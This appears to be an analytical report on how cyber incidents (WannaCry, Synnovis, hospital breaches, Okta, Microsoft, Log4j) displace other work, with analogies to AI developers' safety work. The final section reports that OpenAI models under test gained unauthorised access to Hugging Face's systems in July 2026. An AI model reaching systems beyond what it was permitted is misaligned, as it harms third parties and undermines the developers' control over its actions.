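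The auditors estimated that the NHS cancelled almost 19,500 appointments, including 139 for people who might have cancer. STV News reported in *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* that five hospitals diverted ambulances. National and local NHS staff worked overtime that weekend, according to Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack* (2017). Overtime can hide how much work an incident creates, at least for a few days, because staff give up their free time instead of their usual work.

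*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to measure the lost activity. It compared 34 infected trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and some other services, with uninfected trusts. Its difference-in-differences estimates cover the seven days from the Friday of the attack.

| Outcome | Daily change per infected trust | 95% interval | Total for the week |
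|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | −4.8 (4%) | −7.1 to −2.6 | −1,066 |
| Planned admissions | −10.9 (9%) | −19.1 to −2.7 | −2,176 |
| Accident and emergency (A&E) visits | −19.4 (6%) | −24.6 to −14.2 | −3,760 |
| Cancelled outpatient appointments | +59.7 (50%) | 41.4 to 78.0 | +13,534 |
| Deaths in A&E | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | not estimated |

Nearly all the lost planned admissions were day cases, in which the patient goes home the same day. Hospitals apparently protected most planned treatment that required an overnight stay. The following week, admissions were back to normal and only A&E visits were still slightly low. These losses are much smaller than the drop of about a sixth or more in the American Medicare data.

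Ghafur and colleagues suggest several reasons why deaths did not rise. The kill switch limited the attack, and other hospitals took in diverted patients. Hospitals under stress also tend to move senior doctors and nurses into emergency and critical care. But an earlier study of doctors' strikes, which used the same method, also found no effect on deaths. Its researchers thought they might have had too little data to detect one.

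The WannaCry study may have had too little data to detect a rise in A&E deaths. An average trust had 0.3 deaths a day in A&E, and the interval for the attack's effect runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more, so the study can't rule out a rise of about a third. Its totals suggest that about 28 of the infected trusts had an A&E department. Together they would normally have had about 60 A&E deaths in a week, and 20 more could have gone undetected. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded.

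Ghafur and colleagues counted only deaths in A&E, so they would have missed a rise in deaths among patients already on the wards, which is what Neprash and colleagues found in the United States.

Across England, hospitals recorded 310 deaths in A&E that week, about 11 fewer than expected from other weeks, with an interval from 48 fewer to 27 more. A national increase in A&E deaths of more than about 8 per cent is therefore unlikely. These figures include patients whom ambulances took to other hospitals, but they too exclude deaths on the wards.

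Some evidence suggests that the other trusts had room for the most serious cases. Emergency admissions fell at the infected trusts but were about 1 per cent higher than usual across England. A&E visits across England, however, were about 3,400 below normal, close to the drop of 3,760 at the infected trusts. Ghafur and colleagues attribute the national dip to ordinary fluctuation, but it may instead be that many people with minor problems stayed at home.

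The short disruption and the spare capacity elsewhere probably limited the harm. The mortality result is not good evidence for this, because the study could easily have found no change even if some patients had died because of the attack. It also could not measure complications or the effects of delayed treatment. Nobody knows how long all the patients with cancelled appointments had to wait.

Repairs may have cost much more than the work lost during the week of the attack. Ghafur and colleagues put the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. They also cite a government estimate for the whole NHS of £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for extra IT support during the attack and £73 million for IT support afterwards. The output figure is uncertain because it assumes that the attack disrupted 1 per cent of NHS services. Even so, the attack seems to have created a large amount of technical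 work, although it stopped spreading within hours.

### Synnovis and the hospitals that depended on it

On June 3, 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which does blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists effects at three large hospital trusts, mental health and community services, and family doctors' practices in six London boroughs. According to *Ransomware*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, blood tests and transfusions were among the most disrupted services.

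The Independent reported that hospitals postponed more than 1,000 operations and delayed more than 1,000 cancer treatments. The same report gives 2,000 cancelled outpatient appointments, while The Independent's *Hospital patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS* gives over 10,000 at the two affected trusts it counted. The lower figure may be an early one.

These hospitals still had their surgeons and operating theatres, but many operations are unsafe without prompt blood tests and matched blood for transfusion. The loss of one laboratory service therefore stopped the work of people who had no part in running it. Organisations elsewhere in London also helped to manage the patients, in what NHS England described as a partnership across the city. It did not say how many patients other hospitals took.

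The attack also meant that staff had to review patients' care to find out whether the delays had harmed anyone. The review covered three hospital groups, family doctors in six boroughs and two mental health trusts, according to HSJ, a trade journal for the health service. IT contractors can rebuild a laboratory's computers, but judging whether a late test result changed a patient's treatment requires clinical knowledge. The number of hours clinicians spent on the review is not public.

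In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital did not name the other factors, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*. Without knowing those factors, outsiders can't tell whether the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

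This is still stronger evidence of harm than anything in the WannaCry study, because investigators with the patient's notes could trace how the laboratory delay affected the patient's care. A national comparison could not distinguish a single extra death from normal variation. However, case reviews can't show how many deaths an attack caused in total, because they can miss harm in cases that nobody examines closely.

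### Duration, preparation and dependence

Staff can cover a short incident by volunteering extra hours. Many NHS staff worked a weekend of overtime during WannaCry, but in Ireland managers needed rotas by the sixth day, and more than four months of recovery remained. Once staff can no longer work extra hours, an organisation has to hire help or delay other work. The length of the outage is also a poor guide to the length of the response, since repairs, data entry and reviews of harm can continue long after the systems are running again.

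Preparation can greatly reduce response work. The Irish Department of Health and one independently owned hospital noticed the same attackers before the ransomware ran. The hospital brought in investigators and reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts. The department installed monitoring software that blocked the ransomware on nearly all its systems. The hospital also alerted the HSE, whose staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the threat came from the hospital. PwC thinks the HSE could probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had reacted as the hospital and the department did. A few days of specialist work might then have spared the HSE most of the four months of repairs.

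An English hospital had a similar experience with WannaCry. *Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure* (Adams, Connor and Whittaker, 2019) reports that the hospital's staff installed a protective update on more than 1,500 computers in the weeks before the attack and shut down all systems within 45 minutes of the first call for help. The virus reached only 0.6 per cent of the hospital's hardware, but the hospital still had to interrupt its work as a precaution.

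Preparing for attacks also takes staff time, and in Ireland the COVID-19 pandemic had already taken up some of it. When the attack came, the HSE's most senior cybersecurity specialist was checking the security of the vaccination system instead of doing the usual security reviews. Interviewees also partly blamed the pandemic for delays in replacing old computers. Moving the specialist may have been worthwhile, since the vaccination system was offline for only a few hours. Still, the case shows that displacement can also happen in reverse, when urgent work elsewhere takes people away from security and leaves an organisation more exposed to the next attack.

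A well-prepared hospital can still lose services if it depends on a shared system. The Irish hospital that kept the ransomware out is on PwC's list of centres where radiotherapy stopped, probably because it relied on national systems that the HSE had switched off. The London hospitals similarly depended on Synnovis and could not get their laboratory results back by assigning more of their own staff. An organisation can also depend on a few irreplaceable people, as the HSE did on its IT specialists. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety tests ran on only one computing cluster, or if only one or two engineers knew how to repair its monitoring system.

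Outside help can shorten the interruption considerably. Some Irish hospitals sent cancer patients to nearby private clinics for the new scans they needed to continue radiotherapy. Another hospital had an outside firm check its systems instead of waiting for the central IT office, and resumed critical radiotherapy within a week.

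## Hospital data breaches in which no system stopped working

Most data breaches at American hospitals, such as a lost laptop or an employee opening records without permission, leave every system running. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) found that in the years after a hospital reported a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram (ECG), and heart attack patients became slightly more likely to die within 30 days. The researchers think that new security measures slowed the staff down, but they had no data on those measures. Economists who studied hospitals in Florida, however, found that care became faster after breaches.

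### How these breaches resemble a theft of model weights

Staff keep their tools after most data breaches, as they would after a theft of model weights. Any lost work must therefore come from the response, new controls, a pause, or a shift of money and attention. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* (2019) lists the breaches that Choi and colleagues studied by type:

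| Type of breach | Number |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 112 |
| Theft | 66 |
| Loss | 60 |
| Hacking or IT incident | 44 |
| Other | 13 |
| Improper disposal | 6 |
| Several breaches | 6 |

The counts for each type of breach add up to 307, slightly short of the study's total of 311. Only 44 breaches, about one in seven, were hacking or IT incidents, so ransomware can have played only a small part in the results, despite the headline.

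Hospital data breaches are only partly comparable to the theft of an AI developer's model weights. In the California data that Lee and Choi used, about half the breaches involved a desktop or laptop computer. A hospital that loses a laptop knows what went missing and can encrypt the others, whereas a developer whose weights were stolen over the network would have to find out how the intruder got in and whether they still had access. The hacking incidents are probably the closest match, but the main results are averages over all types of breach.

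### Heart attack care after a breach

Even small delays in treating a heart attack could do harm. Medical guidelines call for patients with chest pain to get an ECG within 10 minutes of arriving, according to Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019). The federal health department publishes each hospital's ECG times and the share of its heart attack patients who die within 30 days.

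Choi and colleagues combined these figures with the department's list of breaches. They had data on 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016, with one record per hospital per year and 14,297 records in all. About a tenth of the hospitals had reported a breach. The researchers used a difference-in-differences regression, which in its standard form splits each record into four parts:

outcome = the hospital's usual level + the change at all hospitals that year + the effect of a breach, by years since the breach + unexplained variation

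The effect of a breach is the estimate of interest, and it is zero for hospitals without one.

In the three years after a breach, the time to an ECG rose by as much as 2.7 minutes and 30-day mortality by as much as 0.36 percentage points. That is 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attack patients:

0.36 ÷ 100 × 10,000 = 36

Security Magazine gives the range as 23 to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. A hospital that treated 200 heart attacks a year would have at most one extra death about every 17 months, which its staff could hardly notice. The ransomware studies found a much larger effect, about 130 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, but only among patients who were in hospital when an attack began. The smaller effect of a data breach would last for years.

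Mortality did not necessarily rise at the breached hospitals. Across the country, it was falling by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2014 because of better treatment. If it fell by 0.8 points over two years at hospitals without a breach, an effect of 0.36 points would mean that it fell by 0.44 points at the breached hospitals. HIPAA Journal quotes the researchers as saying that the effect "effectively erases a year's worth of improvement".

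News reports have also exaggerated the national death toll. When Choi presented early results, MedCity News (2018) reported that breaches were linked to 2,160 additional deaths each year. That number is 0.36 per cent of 600,000, roughly the number of heart attack patients all American hospitals admit in a year, but most hospitals had no breach. If the breached hospitals treated a tenth of the patients, the total would be about 216. It would be somewhat higher if they treated a larger share, which is likely because they tend to be large.

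A related paper, Choi and Johnson's *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (2019), reports higher estimates of 34 to 45 extra deaths per 10,000. (The paper mistakenly gives them per 1,000.) It covers 2,619 hospitals from 2011 to 2015 and adds breaches from a second list, kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The similar results show that the finding doesn't depend on the exact sample. But they aren't an independent replication, because the two papers share two authors, four years of data and presumably most of the hospitals.

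### The case that added controls slow care

Johnson's explanation is that hospitals tighten security after a breach, so clinicians take longer to reach the information they need. Vanderbilt University mentions longer passwords, extra identity checks and faster automatic logouts on idle computers. Each step may take only seconds, but several people may have to log in before a patient gets an ECG, and a forgotten password could add minutes.

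Many hospitals could have made their logins more secure in this period. In 2014, only about half supported two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone (Choi and Johnson, 2021, *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*).

It is also plausible that a few minutes' delay costs lives, because a late ECG can delay the treatment that reopens a blocked artery. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) describes a study of American cities which found that, on the mornings of marathons, ambulances took 4.4 minutes longer to bring patients with heart attacks or cardiac arrests to hospitals near the route. Those patients were also more likely to die within 30 days. This delay came before patients reached hospital, but it was about as long as the delay in ECGs.

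The link between breaches and slower logins is the weak point in this evidence. Choi and colleagues knew which hospitals had reported a breach, but not what each hospital changed afterwards. Johnson told Vanderbilt University that the team could not determine exactly what caused the delays or which security measures might be involved. The title of their article, *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, therefore names a cause they inferred rather than measured.

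Some security measures would not slow clinicians down. When HHS, the US health department, announced a settlement with the health care provider BayCare, it listed steps that included encryption, regular reviews of system activity, staff training and checks that only authorised users can see patient data. A nurse would hardly notice encryption or a review of activity logs. Training takes time, but it doesn't delay the care of a patient with chest pain. Only the access checks could delay a clinician who needs to see a patient's record.

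The government also seldom orders hospitals to make changes. In 2023 HHS received 746 reports of large breaches from health care organisations of all kinds, and it closed seven investigations with settlements and corrective action plans. If orders were as rare between 2012 and 2016, most hospitals that tightened their logins did so by choice. The estimates are averages over all breached hospitals, including any that didn't tighten their logins. If only a quarter did, tighter logins would have to add nearly 11 minutes at each of them to produce an average delay of 2.7 minutes, and it is hard to believe that a password rule would add that much.

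Researchers could test the explanation by comparing hospitals that changed their logins after a breach with hospitals that only encrypted their laptops. If ECG times rose only in the first group, that would be strong evidence that the added controls caused the delays. Records of when staff logged in and how often they got locked out would be even better evidence.

Johnson's advice is sensible even if the explanation is wrong. He suggests that hospitals test how easy new measures are to use and provide an emergency override so clinicians can get urgent information at once. An AI developer could do the same for staff who need quick access to a model to investigate dangerous behaviour.

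### Other explanations for the delay

Several readers of KrebsOnSecurity suggested that badly run hospitals have both poor security and poor care. Consistently bad management would not bias the estimate, because the method compares each hospital with its own past. Choi told MedCity News that the two groups looked similar before the breaches and diverged only afterwards.

A hospital that got worse around the time of its breach is a bigger problem, and Choi and Johnson found signs that this happens. They used monthly ratings from BitSight, a company that scores organisations' security from the outside on a scale from 250 to 900. They compared each hospital with itself over time and included only ratings from before any breach. Each one-point drop in a hospital's rating was associated with about 0.6 per cent higher odds of a breach, so a 50-point drop would correspond to about 35 per cent higher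 odds.

Breaches are therefore more likely when a hospital's security has recently declined. Whatever caused the decline, such as budget cuts or the loss of experienced staff, could also have slowed the emergency department. The difference-in-differences method would then wrongly count the effect of those problems on patients as an effect of the breach.

New technology could have the same effect. Choi and Johnson acknowledge that they did not control for major changes to a hospital's technology. They consider this a minor concern for their own study because 96 per cent of hospitals had certified electronic records by 2015. But the heart attack data begin in 2012, when hospitals were still installing these systems with the help of nearly $40 billion in federal money. A hospital that had just switched from paper might expose patient data by mistake while its clinicians were still learning the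 software.

#### The timing of the effect

Mortality and ECG times kept rising for about three years after a breach before levelling off. Johnson argues that this slow rise suggests the added controls were the cause, rather than the breach itself, because breaches often go unnoticed for a while and hospitals then need time to investigate them and install new measures.

For mortality, this argument fails. The published death rates are averages over 36 months, and averaging makes a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a hospital introduces a new control at the start of the first year and it causes 36 extra deaths per 10,000 patients every year from then on:

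| Year after the breach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per 10,000 in that year | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Extra deaths per 10,000 in the three-year average | 12 | 24 | 36 | 36 |

The published rate rises for three years and then levels off, although the full effect was present from the start. MedCity News reported an increase of 23 deaths per 10,000 heart attack patients after one year and 36 after two. If only a third of the patients in the first figure had their heart attacks after the breach, there must have been about 69 extra deaths per 10,000 among them in that year. Such a large and early effect would be more consistent with a hospital that was already in trouble than with a long wait for new controls.

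ECG times are better evidence because Medicare reports them year by year. According to Dark Reading, three or four years after a breach the delay was still up to two minutes. A lasting delay is better explained by permanent security controls than by the temporary burden of responding to an incident. But a lasting decline in how well the hospital was run could also explain it.

#### Measurement and the choice of outcomes

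One reader of KrebsOnSecurity asked whether hospitals record ECG times automatically or staff enter them after the emergency. If staff enter the times by hand, a slower login could delay the entry without delaying the test. That would explain the longer recorded times but not the extra deaths.

Choi and colleagues also looked at only two outcomes, both for heart attack care. These are reasonable choices because minutes matter in a heart attack, and the two results agree. But Medicare publishes many measures of hospital quality, and the case that slow logins were the cause would be stronger if measures that don't depend on speed had stayed the same. Results for heart attack care also can't show whether the rest of a hospital slowed down.

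The federal list of breaches probably makes the estimates too low. It leaves out smaller breaches, so some hospitals in the comparison group had breaches of their own. It also has no standard hospital identifier, and Lee and Choi, who matched hospitals by name, warn that they may have assigned some breaches to the wrong hospital. Such errors shrink the measured difference between the two groups, so they could hide a real effect but are unlikely to create a false one.

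### Faster care after breaches in Florida

*Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (Chen, Chou and Peng, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared breached hospitals with similar hospitals that had no breach, using Florida's records of individual hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Its main analysis covers 1,295,537 patients who entered 12 hospitals through the emergency department.

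| Outcome | Long-term change after a breach | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival at the emergency department to admission | −0.56 hours | −1.04 to −0.06 |
| Time from admission to the main procedure | −0.18 days | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Heart attack patients who died in hospital | −1 percentage point | −2 to −0.06 |

Patients entered a ward about 34 minutes sooner and had their main procedure about four hours sooner. Mortality fell by 100 deaths per 10,000 heart attack patients and did not change for other patients.

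Chen and colleagues also found that the breached hospitals' information technology became more capable after the breaches, and they suggest that this is why care got better. A hospital that replaces an old record system after a breach may end up with one that is safer and faster.

The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. The Florida interval for heart attack deaths excludes any increase, while the national estimate is an increase of 23 to 36 per 10,000. The outcomes differ slightly, since one study counts deaths in hospital and the other counts deaths within 30 days wherever they happen. A hospital could lower its count of in-hospital deaths by discharging or transferring patients sooner, but that would not explain why patients also had their procedures earlier.

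Twelve hospitals is a very small sample, even with more than a million patients. If one or two of the breached hospitals had opened a new heart unit or expanded their emergency department in those years, the averages could have improved for reasons unrelated to the breaches. The national study covers 311 breaches, so changes at one or two hospitals would affect its averages much less. The Florida study, however, used records of individual patients and some direct information about the hospitals' technology.

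The national study is better evidence of what happens at a typical hospital, but it doesn't settle the question. Breaches may slow heart attack care on average, and the effect probably depends on what a hospital changes. So an AI developer's announcement of tighter security after a breach would be weak evidence of whether its safety work had slowed. Requiring an extra approval for every model test would take time, but a better system for managing access might save some.

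### Advertising, IT and staff spending

Breaches also change what hospitals spend money on. Choi and Johnson's *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with 64 per cent higher annual spending on advertising. Hospitals may lose patients after a breach, and advertising is a way to win them back. Several hospitals and health systems that reported breaches between 2016 and 2018 produced award-winning advertisements within a year.

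This is good evidence that a breach can lead a hospital to spend more on repairing its reputation, which does nothing for security or for patients' health. It doesn't show that the money for the advertisements came from patient care, since a hospital could have used its reserves or cut other administrative costs. Hospitals also spend far more on staff than on advertising, so a large percentage increase in advertising can be a small sum by comparison.

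Spending on information technology (IT) also rises, according to a 2020 study by Choi, Johnson and Lee that Lee and Choi cite. The table gives a rough idea of the amounts, using the California accounts to show average spending per hospital in millions of dollars. Spending on IT staff includes fees for outside professionals.

| | 2012 | 2016 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT staff, breached hospitals | 7.23 | 13.30 | 84% |
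| IT staff, other hospitals | 2.19 | 2.72 | 24% |
| IT equipment and services, breached hospitals | 29.00 | 54.14 | 87% |
| IT equipment and services, other hospitals | 9.71 | 17.37 | 79% |
| All other staff, breached hospitals | 388.65 | 455.64 | 17% |
| All other staff, other hospitals | 174.22 | 194.15 | 11% |

Spending on IT staff grew much faster at the breached hospitals. If it had grown by 24 per cent, as it did at hospitals without a breach, they would have spent about $9 million each in 2016, so the extra spending was about $4.3 million per hospital. That is less than 1 per cent of their spending on all other staff, which also grew faster than at hospitals without a breach. These figures give no sign that the breached hospitals cut their clinical payroll to hire IT specialists.

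These raw averages can't show that breaches caused the difference. The breached hospitals were larger, most were teaching hospitals, and they may have been expanding their IT departments anyway. Some breaches happened early in the period and others late, so the 2012 and 2016 figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

Lee and Choi tested more carefully for a loss of productivity and found no statistically significant change in any of the three years after a breach. With staff and IT spending held constant, the value a hospital produced was 0.5 per cent lower one year after a breach than in the year of the breach, 1.7 per cent higher after two years and 2.5 per cent higher after three. The standard error for the first year gives an interval from about −4 to +3 per cent, so a modest loss remains possible.

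Holding spending constant also limits what the result can show about displacement. If a hospital hired security staff instead of nurses and so treated fewer patients, the lost output would appear in the model as an effect of having fewer nurses, not of the breach. The estimate shows only that hospitals got about as much out of the staff and equipment they had as they would have without a breach.

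## Microsoft and Okta: engineers moved to security after a breach

In 2023, intruders copied data from Okta and Microsoft while both companies' services kept running. Each company later told its engineers to put security first. Okta postponed most of its planned product launches by about 90 days, and Microsoft says it has put the equivalent of tens of thousands of full-time engineers on security. The known delays were to products, and neither company has reported taking people from privacy, reliability or safety teams. However, neither has published staffing figures that could rule this out.

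### Okta's 90-day halt

Okta sells login services, which more than 18,000 organisations used in early 2024. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder could read files in its customer support system. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, put the number of affected customers at 134, less than 1 per cent of the total. Some of the files contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in and can let a thief into an account without a password. One customer, the security company BeyondTrust, noticed an attack on October 2 and alerted Okta (ITPro, *Everything we know so far about Okta’s data breach*), but the intruder kept access for another two weeks.

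On November 29, chief executive Todd McKinnon told investors that the products and features Okta had shown at its October conference would launch about 90 days late. According to the transcript, Refinitiv's *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call* (2023), the one exception was Okta Privileged Access, which controls who can use powerful administrator accounts and went on sale that week as planned. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the delay as a pause on all new products until late winter. It is less clear how much development stopped, since engineers can keep working on a product after its launch date moves.

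McKinnon called the effort "90-day all hands on deck" and spoke of rallying the entire organisation, which had about 5,900 employees. He did not say how many of them changed jobs or which teams they came from. Outside security firms also helped. The programme, known internally as Project Bedrock, had four parts: carrying out security ideas from staff, getting outside experts to review the design of internal systems, changing the company's culture, and making the products themselves safer.

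Many of those ideas were not new. McKinnon told Axios that the sprint had started upgrades the company had postponed (*Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack*, 2024). He said companies usually know what to do, and the difficulty is "more of a question of competing priorities". Other work had therefore been displacing security work at Okta before the breach, and the halt partly reversed this.

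By the end of February 2024, Okta required administrators to give a second proof of identity to log in. It had also restricted its support portal and stopped employees from using personal phones for work or opening personal accounts through Okta. Another feature tied an administrator's session to one network, so that a stolen token would not work elsewhere. Okta added that feature soon after disclosing the breach, so the company might have added it without the sprint.

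The halt seems to have cost Okta little money. Revenue in the quarter to January 2024 was $605 million, 19 per cent more than a year earlier. Executives said the security effort had slowed some parts of the business, but not significantly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In November the company forecast that its operating margin would rise from 13 to 17 per cent in the next financial year, even with more spending on security.

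Okta also cut about 400 jobs, roughly 7 per cent of its staff, in February 2024. Most were supporting roles in sales and marketing, according to Insider Monkey's *Okta, Inc. (NASDAQ:OKTA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). The company presented the cuts as part of a cost-saving effort begun 18 months earlier, so the breach was probably not the main reason.

Some of the delayed products were probably security tools. Okta (2024) wrote in a white paper that it had announced many features at the October conference that would improve customers' security, and only Privileged Access was exempt from the delay. Customers may therefore have waited longer for protection while Okta secured its own systems. An AI developer that froze all product work after a breach could similarly delay a safeguard against misuse.

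After the 90 days, Okta turned the sprint into a long-term programme. In *Introducing the Okta Secure Identity Commitment*, an email to staff, McKinnon (2024) called the sprint "just the beginning". Product launches resumed, and by July 2024 a tool that detects attacks on logged-in users had reached early access, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The security programme was still running in August 2025, when Okta (2025) published an update on it.

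### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

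The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who has one can forge tokens. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts too.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. At the time, staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but the company stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had not yet built a system to replace keys automatically, or an alert to warn staff about old ones. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.

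This is the clearest case at either company of an incident displacing protective work and contributing to harm. The incident was an outage, not a security breach, but a breach could lead to harm in the same way. Microsoft paused a routine task because it seemed risky and had not resumed it two years later. A precautionary pause in safety testing could also cause harm if nobody has to restart the tests by a set date.

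The response to the theft was also long. The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15 and told Microsoft the next day. On June 26, Microsoft realised that the hackers were forging tokens and began an all-hands investigation that ran overnight. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had got the key, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption, and assigned a team to each. The company had shut the hackers out by the end of June and finished the main repairs by July 3. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating and did not know how the hackers had got the key.

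The Board does not say how many people were on the 46 teams or what they would otherwise have been doing. But the case shows that response work can continue long after the repairs if investigators cannot find the cause.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It recommended that the company's leaders consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, so that feature work would not compete with security for resources.

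### How Microsoft counts its engineers

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating, and expanded it in May 2024. *Securing our future* (2024), a Microsoft progress post, gave the first engineer count, and the company updated it in posts with the same title in April and November 2025.

| Date of post | Work on the initiative, as Microsoft describes it |
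|---|---|
| September 2024 | Equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers |
| April 2025 | Equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months |
| November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time |

These figures measure labour, not people. Two engineers who each spend half their time on security count as one. The April 2025 version gives enough detail to work out a total:

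34,000 engineers × 11 months = 374,000 engineer-months

Microsoft says this is the work done "since inception", but the initiative was then more than 17 months old. If the total covers the whole period, the average was only about 21,000 full-time engineers. If it covers the first 11 months, Microsoft was repeating its figure from September 2024. Microsoft also doesn't explain in the posts which tasks count as security work, or how much of it engineers would have done anyway. The figures therefore can't show how many people Microsoft took off other projects.

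The wording has also changed. A Portuguese press release from Microsoft (2026) describes a team equivalent to 35,000 engineers dedicated exclusively to digital security. Readers could easily think this means 35,000 people had left their old jobs.

The latest update, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), gives results instead of an engineer count. It lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, the other ten have made less progress, more than two and a half years after the launch.

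Some of the results affect engineers' ordinary work. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that default settings now stop 83 per cent of its pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, from downloading packages from unapproved sources. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees completed a mandatory training course. Such measures take time from every team, including those that work on privacy or AI safety, though perhaps only a few hours a year per person. Other work now needs fewer people because automated systems help patch about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers, the isolated environments in which cloud software runs.

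### The hours one department spent on Log4j

Neither company has published the hours its staff spent on response work. A better measurement comes from the US government's response to a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program does. Developers had built it into thousands of products. When the flaw became public in December 2021, organisations around the world had to find and update the affected programs before attackers could exploit the flaw.

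One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 years of work for one person, or three months of full-time work for about 66 people. The Board does not name the department or give the size of its security staff, so the share of their time this took is unknown.

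The Board reported that such efforts delayed other mission-critical work, including the response to other vulnerabilities. It also warned that burnout could drive people out of the profession. The delays came from the effort to prevent a breach, and the Board had found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw.

This is stronger evidence of a threat to protective work than Okta's product halt. An urgent security problem needs people with security skills, who usually have other security work to do. At an AI developer, the safety work most at risk would probably be work that depends on the same specialists, such as securing the environments in which staff test models for hacking ability. Managers would have less reason to move alignment researchers, who would be less useful to the investigation.

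### Which work the companies displaced

Okta's delay is good evidence that a breach can displace product work even when every system still runs, because the company postponed planned launches and named the breach as the reason. Microsoft's case is weaker evidence. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the blog Thurrott, disputes the company's claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft kept developing its main software platforms, which it had stopped doing for a security campaign in 2002. Microsoft may have found the engineering time by slowing many projects slightly, by hiring, or by counting work that was already under way.

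Both companies naturally delayed product features, since a late feature loses some sales but rarely endangers anyone. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would delay a new product before it delayed a safety test. But McKinnon ranked security above everything else at Okta, and an instruction that broad could also take time from privacy reviews or from work to prevent outages. Neither company has reported that this happened, though neither had much reason to report it.

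### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Both companies got important facts about their breaches wrong at first. In late November 2023, Okta disclosed that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users, far more than the 134 customers it had reported earlier that month. McKinnon said staff had first run only a quick version of some reports and later checked them in full.

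Microsoft's error is more troubling because the company knew about it. In a September 2023 post, it wrote that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file saved when a system fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. But it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk.

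Companies also have reasons to make a security effort sound large. McKinnon told investors that the sprint was partly meant to set a tone for customers, investors and employees. Microsoft's engineer count also helps to reassure customers, and no outside auditor appears to have checked it. Joyce (2024), a Board member, provides some independent support for the effort itself, reporting in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board* significant work by Microsoft to improve its basic security. But the post came out five months before the first engineer count, so it can't confirm that number.

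The most believable statements are ones that outsiders can check or that embarrass the company. Customers could see whether Okta's products launched late and whether administrators had to use a second proof of identity. McKinnon had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that Okta had put off security upgrades. Claims about how many people moved are much harder to check. When a developer announces that it has moved staff to security, as Anthropic did in 2026, outsiders also need to know what those people worked on before and who, if anyone, took over that work.

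## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI's response

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI stopped many of its research workloads, including some safety tests, and was still restarting them six weeks later. But it gave safety research priority in the restart and moved staff into security, safety and alignment. The incident displaced some core safety work for a few weeks, but OpenAI probably did more safety work afterwards than before.

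### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys, then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Outside forensic specialists helped, and teams across the company worked around the clock.

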